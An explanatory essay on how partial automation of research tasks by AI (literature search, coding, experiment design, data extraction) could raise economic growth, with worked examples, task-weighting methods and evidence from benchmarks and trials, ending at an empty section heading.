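# Partial Automation of Research by AI and Its Effect on Economic Growth

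## What partial automation of research is and why growth depends on it

Partial automation of research means using artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the work of finding new knowledge, while people do the rest. It interests economists because new knowledge is the main source of long-run growth in rich countries. If AI makes research faster, the effect on incomes could eventually exceed the savings from AI in offices and factories.

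One project that people and AI shared in this way was a search for a drug against dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness in rich countries. The nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse ran it with Robin, a group of cooperating AI agents. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, such as editing and running code.) Ghareeb and Chang (2025) report in *Robin* that the system searched the literature and chose a strategy of getting the cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer at the back of the eye, to swallow more debris. People tested a first batch of candidate drugs in the laboratory, and a compound called Y-27632 had the desired effect. Robin then proposed a gene-sequencing experiment to find out why. According to FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, staff ran that experiment, and an agent called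 Finch analysed the data and found that the compound increased the cells' production of a pump that moves fats out of them. Robin used the results of the first batch to propose a second, which people also tested. The best drug in that batch was ripasudil, which doctors already use in the eye.

Robin generated all the hypotheses, experiment choices and data analyses, and people did all the physical work. Ghareeb and Chang call the approach "semi-autonomous", which seems right. The project also stopped well short of a treatment. Nature Asia, reporting the work's publication in *Nature* in May 2026, noted that preclinical tests and clinical trials would still have to follow. Robin's share of the work is therefore much smaller when measured by the years and dollars it takes to turn a hypothesis into a medicine on sale than when measured by the number of hypotheses.

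### Research tasks and who does them

A research task is one separable piece of work, such as screening papers or monitoring a training run. Research can be divided into tasks more or less finely. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives the example of an economics project that uses confidential US government data. The economist has to think of a question, get approval from the Census Bureau, find a nearby data centre with access, learn how the databases work, write the statistical code, check the findings for robustness and clear the results for release. AI can write the code, but the time needed for approval still depends on the Census Bureau.

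Partial automation means that AI does some research tasks, or some steps of a task, while people remain necessary for the rest. Full automation means that AI can do every task in a research field, so progress requires no human work. A field in which AI does 95 out of 100 tasks is still only partly automated, and how fast people do the other five still affects its progress.

Two easily confused fractions come up often in this subject. The automation share is the fraction of a field's research tasks that machines do, including AI. Microscopes, centrifuges and statistical software count as machines, so the automation share was already well above zero before chatbots. The cost share is the fraction of a research budget that goes to a task or a type of input. A machine that is very good at its task can have a tiny cost share. For example, a computer runs a regression on a million observations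 in seconds for almost no money, while a person would need a lifetime. Benjamin Jones puts the cost share of labour at around two thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries. The remaining third pays for buildings and materials as well as machines, and AI can replace only part of it.

In the same model, a laboratory hands a task to AI only when a dollar spent on the machine buys at least as much of the task as a dollar spent on a researcher. An agent that can do the task well, but at twice a scientist's cost, therefore goes unused and has no effect.

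### Three changes that look alike

"AI is speeding up research" can mean three different things.

Partial automation can mean that AI takes over a task that people used to do. For example, the AI system Robin took over choosing the next experiment from scientists. The automation share rises, and researchers can spend the hours they save on the remaining tasks. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Benjamin Jones (2026) described this as automation giving scarce labour more leverage.

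It can also mean that AI gets better at a task it already does, which leaves the automation share unchanged. A new version of Robin might analyse the same sequencing data with fewer errors, or equally well at a tenth of the price. The lower price counts as an improvement because what matters here is how much of the task gets done per dollar.

Partial automation can also mean that AI helps a person do a task faster. For example, a biologist might still write a laboratory protocol herself, but use a chatbot to draft it in one hour instead of three.

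Whether AI helps with a task or takes it over depends on how narrowly the task is defined. If "writing the protocol" is split into looking up concentrations, drafting the steps and checking them, AI may have taken over the first two and left the third to the biologist. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses these narrower definitions. In its model of the economy, a better computer improves only the tasks that computers do, and workers gain because their own tasks complement those. Either description works for an estimate, as long as nobody counts the same saved hour under both.

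It matters for growth whether machines take over new tasks or only get better at old ones. Jones and Tonetti found in US data since 1950 that, task by task, machines had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. When a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine, the two cost about the same, so the switch itself gains almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the machine's pace. Jones and Tonetti estimated that if machines had improved just as fast but had never moved beyond the tasks they did in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in US private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. I would not rely on the exact figure, since their paper is a preliminary draft and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to work out which tasks had moved from people to machines, a measurement they call "heroic". The paper also concerns the whole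 economy and not research, but the mechanism should carry over, because an AI that only gets better at a fixed list of tasks eventually runs out of things to speed up.

### Why growth depends on new ideas

Average income in the US, adjusted for inflation, is about 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870. That is growth of roughly 2% a year, a rate Charles Jones (2026) describes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* as stable over 150 years. Very little of this growth came from doing more of what people did in 1870. Benjamin Jones gives the example of the trip from Illinois to California, which once took five or six months by covered wagon and now takes under five hours by jet, an improvement that adding more wagons could not have produced.

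A country can grow for a while by adding equipment and workers, but a second tractor on the same field adds less than the first. By contrast, any number of people can use an idea at once, and it doesn't wear out. Poorer countries can grow fast by adopting ideas that already exist elsewhere. Rich countries have mostly done that, so they need new ideas to keep growing.

The usual measure of this kind of progress is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that output in private business outside farming rose by 2.6% in 2025 and the combined inputs by 1.7%. TFP, which is roughly the difference, rose by 0.8%. It also grew by an average of 0.8% a year over 1987–2024, according to the Bureau's longer table, *Productivity, output, and inputs in the private nonfarm business*.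 Because TFP growth is the part of output growth that the inputs don't account for, it reflects better management and measurement error as well as new technology.

These numbers are consistent with the 2%, because income per person also grows when workers have more equipment and schooling, and because the two series cover different periods and different parts of the economy. But the size of the effect in a claim that AI will raise growth "by a tenth" depends on which growth rate is meant. A tenth of 2% is 0.2 percentage points a year, and a tenth of 0.8% is 0.08.

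What connects research to TFP is the ideas production function, an equation that relates research inputs and existing knowledge to the rate of new knowledge. In words:

*new knowledge per year = combined output of all research tasks × a factor that depends on what people already know*

AI affects the combined output of research. The speed-up is the factor by which progress per dollar or per year of research rises, so if the same budget produces 40% more progress than before, the speed-up is 1.4. Diminishing returns to research (β), or how much harder further progress becomes as knowledge accumulates, can counteract this speed-up.

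Research and development is a small part of the economy, about 3% of GDP in rich countries. The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, puts it at 2.7% of their combined GDP in 2024, unchanged since 2020. The *Executive Summary* of NCSES, the US federal statistics agency for science, puts the American share at 3.4%. Laboratory science of the Robin kind is less typical of research and development than one might think. Businesses carried out 77% of American research and development in 2024, and two thirds of the total was experimental development, which means turning existing knowledge into new or better products and processes.

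Because research is such a small share of GDP, AI that only made it cheaper would add little to the economy. If AI cut the cost of today's research by a fifth and nobody did any more research, the saving would be a fifth of 3%, or 0.6% of GDP. This is a level effect, a one-time, permanent increase in the size of the economy that leaves its growth rate unchanged. A growth effect permanently raises the growth rate. If growth went from 2% to 2.2% a year, the economy would be about 7% larger after 35 years than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would keep widening. Whether faster research brings a growth effect or only a large level effect depends mostly on those diminishing returns.

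Past inventions give some reason for caution about how much AI will raise growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an argument by Charles Jones that starts from the inventions of the past 150 years, such as electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Many of them automated some research work through better instruments and computers, yet none visibly moved the US economy off its 2% growth path. One reading is that partial automation does little for growth. Another is that growth would have slowed without it, and that all of these inventions were needed just to keep the rate at 2%. The historical average is consistent with both. On the second reading, AI could contribute a great deal to growth without changing the growth rate, so its effect should be measured against the same economy without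 AI rather than against the previous year's growth rate.

### Bottlenecks

A combine harvester brings in millions of pounds of corn in a day, far more than people could harvest by hand, but a family eating at a restaurant does not get its meal any sooner. Somebody still has to cook the food and carry it to the table, much as they did fifty years ago. Cooking and serving are bottlenecks, tasks that other tasks cannot replace and that therefore limit the whole process. Benjamin Jones uses this example to explain how computers could improve enormously while the productivity of the whole economy only about tripled in fifty years. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, makes the general point that growth is held back by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

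AI can speed up some steps of a research project while people still have to do others. At Stanford, a team of AI agents called the Virtual Lab designed 92 nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) reports that the design took a few days, where human researchers would have needed weeks or months. Laboratory scientists then had to make and test the candidates, two of which bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus. The scientists also had to sort through the agents' suggestions, because the agents didn't know what equipment was available. An even faster design step would barely have shortened the project, because the laboratory work would have taken just as long.

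Slow tasks hold back fast ones more in some fields than in others. Drug development, for example, has to wait for cells to grow and for results from patients, while pure mathematics has no such delays. Economists express the strength of this effect as a single number, the bottleneck parameter (θ). The lower θ is, the more strongly the weakest tasks limit the result.

### From a task to the growth rate

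As of December 2026, AI agents can carry out an entirely computer-based study, from the literature review to the finished paper. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes an experiment in which agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks, on broad themes that people had set. The agents' papers scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and clarity, but only 20% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human ones. Agents did worse on open-ended questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that a Princeton-led team gave agents six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' authors rejected both attempts. That test covered only two cases, the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and models have improved since. People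 still carry out most physical experiments.

Getting from facts like these to a number for economic growth takes several steps, and a mistake in any one of them carries through to the end. There may also be a loop, if faster growth and better AI speed up research again; in the extreme that would mean explosive growth, growth whose rate itself keeps rising. Leaving the loop aside, the chain is:

1. List the research tasks of a field and weigh each by the time or money it takes.
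2. Measure what AI achieves on each task, in hours, cost and quality.
3. Combine these gains into one speed-up for the field, allowing for bottlenecks.
4. Check whether the additional papers, code or drug candidates amount to additional knowledge, and correct the speed-up if they don't.
5. Convert the corrected speed-up into TFP growth, and TFP growth into growth of the economy.

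## Listing the tasks of a research field and weighing them

An estimate starts with the outcome the research is meant to improve, because that outcome determines the list of tasks. Benjamin Jones allows for narrow outcomes, such as the structure of one protein, broader ones, such as a new drug for a particular cancer, and very broad ones, such as the TFP of a whole economy. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, performs most of the work needed to find a protein's structure, but only one of the many steps in developing a cancer drug.

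Jones sketches the other steps. Researchers look for a mutation that drives the cancer and work out what the affected protein does. They can't determine this from the folded shape alone, because chemical changes the cell later makes to the protein also affect its activity. Measuring those changes requires instruments such as mass spectrometers. The team then has to find a compound that disrupts the cancer strongly enough with few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. In Jones's economics project on confidential census data, the slow steps are official approval and clearance, and much of the remaining work is done at a keyboard. An AI that writes excellent statistical code would take over a good part of the economist's work but very little of the drug team's.

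No single list of research tasks exists for national productivity, so a national estimate needs lists for several fields, weighted by what the economy spends on each. About two thirds of American research and development spending goes to experimental development, so lists drawn only from university science would leave out most of that spending.

### How finely to divide the work

O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks of about 1,000 occupations. Economists have used it to estimate how many jobs AI might affect and how much AI might add to GDP, but its task descriptions are too broad for estimating how much of research AI can automate. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows this for researchers at leading AI companies. The closest occupation in the database is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and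 the first of its 15 tasks is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That description covers almost everything such a researcher does, so the question of whether AI can do the task has no sensible answer.

Many entries also combine several activities. For example, one task for laboratory workers is to select the banding methods for identifying chromosome pairs. An AI might choose the method well but be unable to prepare a slide. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) found this problem throughout the database, so in *Where can AI be used?* they broke its roughly 20,000 tasks into simpler activities before matching AI products to them.

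Epoch AI made a new list of more than sixty tasks for AI research alone. It split a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times, a rule that would work in any field. In a biology laboratory, "run the experiment" would become at least two tasks, because booking the equipment and handling the cells require very different machines. Epoch AI also divided the work more finely where it depends on judgement, such as deciding whether to try a promising training method at a larger scale, because people disagree about how well AI can make such decisions.

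The list has six phases, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The Run phase starts with, for example, a finished test and the software around it, and ends with a set of results. It has three parts:

- monitoring runs
- keeping large clusters of computers healthy and busy
- keeping the service that answers users' requests stable

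Monitoring in turn contains single tasks, such as watching a training run (the process in which an AI model learns from data), catching problems as they appear and returning the run to a healthy state. A list with one line for "running experiments" would hide differences in how often AI agents succeed at different parts of that work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

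Epoch AI rated each task by how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
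| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

If an agent notices that a training run has gone wrong and suggests possible causes, but an engineer makes the diagnosis and restarts the run, the task would rate about a 2. If the agent also makes the diagnosis and restarts the run, and the engineer only approves, it would rate a 4. Epoch AI's own staff assigned the ratings and call them quite subjective. But other organisations have adopted the scheme, including OpenAI, which sorted its coding agents' work into the six phases, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

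To turn ratings into an automation share, someone has to decide which rating counts as automated. Anthropic applied the scale to records of its own AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, 26% was at level 4 and none was at level 5. The automation share could therefore be over 90%, 26% or zero, depending on whether the cut-off is level 3, 4 or 5. If automation means that a machine does the task, level 4 is the sensible cut-off, provided that supervision is listed as a separate human task.

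Epoch AI wrote its list partly to avoid "streetlighting", or measuring whatever is easiest to measure. Tests of AI tend to use problems with clear right answers, such as a program that either runs or doesn't. Few of them cover coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. An estimator who takes the task list from the available tests will probably overestimate the automation share, because AI does best on those tasks. It is safer to list the tasks researchers actually do and leave a blank wherever nobody has measured what AI can do.

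### Weighing by hours and by cost

Once the tasks are listed, they need weights. If every line gets the same weight, an activity's share of the total depends on how many lines the list's writer gave it. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) sorted O\*NET's statements about knowledge work into 18 kinds of activity and found 1,732 statements for analysis and 403 for advising. They warn that these counts are not labour-market weights. If the database's editors had described advising in more detail, its count would have risen without anyone giving more advice. Cai and colleagues found that 1.6% of work activities account for over 60% of the market value of AI systems. Market value reflects where buyers spend money on AI rather than where people spend their time, but the finding suggests how unequal the lines on such a list can be.

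The calculations use an invented team, and all its numbers are illustrative. Ten equally paid researchers each work 40 hours a week to develop a battery that survives more charging cycles. The table below shows how they divide their time before they use any AI. The last column weights the same tasks by cost, assuming that two thirds of the budget goes to pay, about the average that Jones reports for research, and that all of the remaining third goes to equipment, materials and space for experiments.

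| Research task | Hours per week | Share of hours | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and reading literature | 40 | 10% | 7% |
| Writing code | 80 | 20% | 13% |
| Choosing hypotheses and designing experiments | 40 | 10% | 7% |
| Running experiments | 120 | 30% | 53% |
| Analysing data | 60 | 15% | 10% |
| Writing up and coordination | 60 | 15% | 10% |

If AI took over the literature work and the design, it would do two of the six tasks, or a third of the list, but those tasks take up only 20% of the hours. Writing code and running experiments are also two tasks, and they take up 50%.

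Weighting tasks by hours measures how much of the researchers' work AI could take over, while weighting them by cost measures how much of the budget is at stake. An AI that did all the coding for free would save 20% of the team's time but only 13% of its budget. Experiments count for more when tasks are weighted by cost, because they take up 30% of the hours but more than half the budget. An estimate of gains in progress per dollar therefore can't rely on hours alone, especially in fields with expensive laboratories.

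For the tasks that humans do, however, hours are a good weight. In Jones's model, researchers are equally productive at every task and no task can replace another, so a laboratory that spends its budget well gives each human task the same amount of time. Work that takes twice as many hours should therefore count as twice as many tasks. The team's coding then counts as a fifth of the human tasks, whether it takes up one line of the list or ten. The hours of researchers who earn much more than others should count for more.

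The hours also have to come from before AI took over the tasks. Once an agent writes all the code, researchers spend no time on it, so a new survey of their hours would give coding a weight of zero. Budgets have a similar problem, because the share spent on machines can understate the share of tasks they do. Jones's numerical examples assume that machines already do half of all research tasks but account for a third of the spending. With bottlenecks of medium strength (θ = −1), this implies that machines get four times as much done per dollar as people. The gap between the two shares grows as machines improve.

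Data on researchers' hours are harder to get than data on their pay. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. They described coding, debugging and monitoring training runs as time-consuming. High-level planning took relatively little time, but they considered it crucial. Some of their descriptions suggested that agents able to handle the engineering tasks Owen showed them could take over half of their working hours. One participant stressed that the effect on research might be much larger or smaller than the share of hours taken over. Owen named measuring researchers' time as a natural next step. Without time records, anyone estimating the weights has to ask the researchers or guess, and should then try several sets of weights.

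Weighing tasks by hours still makes sense in the planning example, even though a bad choice of direction can waste months of everybody's work. An AI that took over the planning would free only the few hours that planning takes. It could also make the plans better or worse, but an estimate needs a separate measurement of that effect. Giving planning a larger weight because it is important would overstate the hours that AI saves.

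### Which tasks AI takes over

For each task on the list, the estimator has to check whether AI gets at least as much done per dollar as a person. Jones expresses this adoption test as a ratio, which has to be at least 1:

*cost advantage of AI = (task output per dollar spent on AI) ÷ (task output per dollar spent on a person)*

Output has to mean usable output, so failed attempts and the time people spend finding them belong in the cost.

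Suppose one of the battery researchers needs four hours to write a simulation script, at $75 an hour, so the script costs $300. An agent charges $20 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and a researcher needs half an hour to check each attempt. An attempt then costs $57.50. A working script takes two attempts on average, so it costs $115. The cost advantage is 300 ÷ 115, or about 2.6, and the team uses the agent. Now suppose the agent succeeds just as often, but its errors are subtle and each check takes two hours. An attempt then costs $170 and a working script $340. The cost advantage falls to about 0.9, and the researcher writes the script herself. Even if the agent were free, the checks alone would cost $300, as much as writing the script by hand.

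An agent's success rate means little unless we also know how much it costs to check whether the agent succeeded. Wages also matter, because an agent at a given price has a smaller advantage where researchers earn less. Since prices and success rates change, many tasks can become worth automating within a few months, so any estimate of the share of tasks automated needs a date.

### From a benchmark to an automation share

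A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems. Jones uses PaperBench, a benchmark from 2025, to show how benchmarks can supply the numbers for an estimate. In PaperBench, an AI has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The developers divided this work into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately, and recorded how well people did and how long people and AI took. An estimator can use those records to identify the tasks that AI does reliably, calculate the cost per success for AI and for people, and count the tasks that pass the adoption test. The automation share for replication is that count divided by the total number of tasks. According to Jones, the best AI at the time managed 21% of the tasks.

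The 21% score is far out of date, but the method has problems that better models won't fix. An average of 21% could mean that AI always completes the same fifth of the tasks, or that it completes each task a fifth of the time. In the first case, AI can automate a fifth of the work. In the second, it could automate anywhere from none to all of the work, depending on how hard it is to check its output. The developers' records of individual tasks can show which case is true.

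Replication is also only part of research, because someone else has already chosen the question and the method, and found that the method works. Hua and colleagues make the same point about SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix real reported faults in software. A high score shows that an agent can write a fix that passes the benchmark's checks when given the fault report and the existing code, but it gives no direct evidence that the agent can clarify what users need, review colleagues' code or plan a release.

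The score therefore applies only to the hours that the benchmark covers. Suppose a benchmark like PaperBench existed for batteries and covered the invented team's coding, experiments and data analysis, which together take 65% of its hours. If AI passed the adoption test on 21% of that work, it would take over 0.21 × 65%, or about 14% of the team's hours. Estimating how much AI could take over of the 35% of hours outside the benchmark would require separate evidence.

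A more recent test comes closer to covering a whole job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI do tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and four other models. None of the six met its standard for an employee.

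Estimating how much work AI saves requires comparing the time a person takes to bring the AI's draft up to standard with the time the same person takes without AI. The first result doesn't show that AI can do 65% of the work, because a research plan that earns two thirds of the points may need ten more minutes from a person or a completely new start. Nor does the second result show that AI can do none of it. If finishing a draft that failed the employee standard takes one hour and doing the task from scratch takes four, AI has still saved three hours of human work.

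### Tasks that are missing from the list

Even careful task lists leave out some work. A Stanford project called TaskNet interviewed 132 people in six occupations and condensed their answers into 202 task statements. Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* reports that 79 of these had no counterpart in O\*NET. When the lists were checked against tasks reported by workers whose interviews had not gone into them, TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks and O\*NET 79%. Switching lists raised estimates of how far AI could affect an occupation in some cases and lowered them in others, so missing tasks don't bias the estimates in a predictable direction.

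Tasks that AI creates are easier to overlook, because no record of past work contains them. Jones expects laboratories to add verification tasks wherever one mistake can ruin a whole project, and notes that AI could do more of the work if it became good at checking itself. Jones also cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers greatly improved key tasks, but people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because new tools can create new work for people. Some tasks will also disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise an experiment's main findings, which AI systems may not need if they can pass on results in other ways.

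If an agent takes over all 80 weekly hours of the invented team's coding, but the researchers spend 20 hours a week checking its code, the agent frees 60 hours, or 15% of the team's time instead of 20%. Checking becomes a seventh task on the list, and it will take more than 20 hours if the agent writes more code than the researchers used to.

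## Searching, reading and criticising the literature

Searching and reading take up 40 of the hypothetical battery team's 400 weekly hours. Most of the evidence on how much of this work AI can do comes from medicine, where researchers write systematic reviews. For each review, they try to find every study on a narrow question, following written rules about where to search and which studies to include. These rules let an evaluator compare an AI system's choices with people's, paper by paper.

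Reviewing the literature involves finding candidate papers, screening out the irrelevant ones, extracting data from the rest, synthesising the results into an answer and criticising the studies behind it. AI is much better at some of these steps than at others, and it seems to be weakest at finding papers.

### Finding and screening papers

Evaluators mostly judge literature searches by recall, the share of the relevant papers that a search finds, and precision, the share of the papers it returns that are relevant. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven deep research agents, which search in many steps and then write a long report, by comparing the papers they found with those that experts had cited in survey articles. The best of the seven, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21%. Three newer agents reached 25% at most, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

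These figures probably understate the agents' performance, because an expert's reference list is a poor standard to measure them against. According to *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), authors regularly cite papers for reasons other than topic, such as to credit software. Researchers also disagree about which studies to include. In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (2025), Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues had two junior researchers review the same question from the same briefing, one with AI tools and one without. The AI-assisted researcher chose 22 studies and the other chose 20, but only 4 were on both lists. Measured against the human-only list, the AI-assisted researcher had a recall of 20%, about the same as o3, yet Egan and colleagues judged both lists credible.

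How much of the relevant literature a search finds depends heavily on the method. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, a system that read the whole starting paper and then followed chains of references had about ten times the recall of plain keyword searches. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), a language model wrote database searches for 81 published medical reviews. Average recall was 62% at first, but 35 searches found every study in the review and 18 found none. After the developers improved the method, 62 searches found every study and 3 found none. A search that misses every study in the review can still return hundreds of papers, so its user may not notice the failure.

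AI screens candidate studies very well once somebody has collected them. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a system called otto-SR, which screened 32,357 records from five finished reviews. It kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, while graduate-level researchers kept 81.7%. It rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant records, and the researchers rejected 98.1%.

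One of the five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* had 3,966 records and 20 eligible studies. At otto-SR's rates, AI would pass on about 19 of the eligible studies and 83 irrelevant papers, while the researchers would pass on about 16 eligible studies and 75 irrelevant papers. Someone would still have to read about a hundred papers, but that is much less work than screening four thousand. Of the three general-purpose models tested on those five reviews, two found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review and removed 62–97% of the screening work. The third removed even more work, but its recall fell as low as 77%.

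The otto-SR team also used the system to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, a publisher of medical systematic reviews. It found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had found 64, though some of the extra studies may be newer. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Cao's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a conference abstract about the same system, reports that this took two days and would traditionally take about 12 work-years. That comparison should also include the hours of the two people who reviewed every discrepancy.

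### Extracting data and writing the synthesis

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a good test of data extraction. In six reviews already under way, Anthropic's model Claude extracted data from 63 studies and a person checked the results, while a separate group extracted the same data by hand. Accuracy was 91% with AI and 89% without, and major error rates were almost equal, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The AI-assisted method took a median of 41 minutes less per study, including the human check. These were early versions of Claude, so the saving could well be larger now.

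Other results are less favourable. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, AI extracted 73% of the data correctly on average. It got a quarter of the cost data wrong and made at least one error in every study. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a randomized trial in which people using AI finished about a fifth faster, but the difference could be due to chance. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot with two medical researchers in which AI cut the time per item by 27% and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

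Missing data is a bigger problem than wrong data. It was the most common error in Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison, with and without AI. Most of what the models in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) extracted was correct, but they left out key information. A person can quickly check a wrong number against the paper, but has to reread the paper to notice a missing one. Many reviews already have two people extract the same data separately. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose replacing one of them with AI and having a person compare the two versions. That seems sensible, since the two AI tools they tested invented 4% of the data.

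For synthesis, Egan and colleagues recorded the hours their two researchers spent on each phase:

| Phase | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing papers | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesising | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

AI saved 40 hours in three phases and added almost 13 in the other two. The researcher without AI had engaged with the papers more deeply while scanning them, and so selected papers faster. The AI-assisted draft was stilted and needed more revision. The overall saving was 23%, but timing only the analysis phase would have given 56%. These results are anecdotal because the comparison had one person on each side and used AI tools from early 2024.

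AI can now do parts of literature synthesis at an expert's level. Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026) describes OpenScholar, a language model connected to a store of 45 million papers. Its answers to scientific questions were more helpful than experts' around 50–70% of the time, although its developers say such systems can't fully automate synthesis. Avis (2026) tried several kinds of AI tool on nineteen evidence reviews for policymakers and similarly found them promising early in the research but limited on complex questions.

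*AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that does a whole meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results from many studies. The system found five of the seven studies included in a meta-analysis done by humans. It also added three others, and the human meta-analysis's lead author judged one of them irrelevant.

### Invented references

Invented references are the best-known failure, and probably the easiest to fix. In the OpenScholar tests, the older model GPT-4o made up 78–90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as an expert's. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that 3–13% of the web links that ten AI systems cited had probably never existed. When they gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. The research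 agent in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) follows a stricter method and can cite only from a list of references already confirmed to exist.

Many researchers evidently don't check that the references AI gives them exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases of real papers for 111 million references and measured how much the share without a match had risen since before ChatGPT. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) that were later published in journals, and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

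An audit in *The Lancet*, summarised in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), found about 51 fake references per 10,000 biomedical papers at the end of 2025, far fewer than the roughly 1,400 implied by Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive. Both teams found a steep rise. The *Lancet* team counted only references it could individually identify as fake, so its figure is probably too low, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate may include some ordinary errors.

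If AI saves a quarter of the time after checking, as the small tests above suggest, the battery team gets back 10 hours a week, or 2.5% of its working time. Better models will raise that share, but it can't go above 10%, because the team spends only 40 of its 400 weekly hours on the task.

### Criticism, and the trial with 31,020 preprints

Some criticism follows a checklist. Medical reviewers, for example, rate each study's risk of bias with fixed questions, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. otto-SR's ratings agreed almost perfectly with the reference ratings on two such checklists (0.98 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on another (0.74).

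Open-ended criticism is harder to score. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured what authors did after receiving it. The team took preprints posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024 and randomly chose about half. Authors in this group got an email with a link to AI feedback on their own paper, and the other authors got nothing. The analysis covered 31,020 papers that still had only one version when the feedback went out.

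Over the next month, authors in the feedback group posted 0.044 revised versions per paper and the others 0.039. That is an increase of 12.55%, but only one extra revision for every 200 papers. Among the author groups, the effect was statistically significant only for less established authors. It was about 20% for those working outside English-speaking countries and those with a low h-index (a measure of how often others cite a researcher's papers), and 19% for those early in their careers. Papers with few references also showed a significant effect, of 26%. The estimates for more established authors were close enough to zero that they could be due to chance, though this alone doesn't prove that the groups respond differently.

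A revision shows that an author thought a new version was worth posting, but not that the AI's comments were right, that the paper got better or that anybody learned anything new. Some authors may have revised only because an email reminded them of the paper. Wang and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain everything, because authors who got feedback also used AI more in their later writing and tended to make substantive revisions. The increase in AI use is weak evidence, since an email about AI feedback could itself have prompted authors to use AI. On the other hand, the average includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger. The feedback also came from a 2024 system and arrived one to five months after posting, when many authors had presumably moved on. An estimator shouldn't use the 12.55% as a speed-up, because the trial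 didn't measure research progress.

### The burden of knowledge

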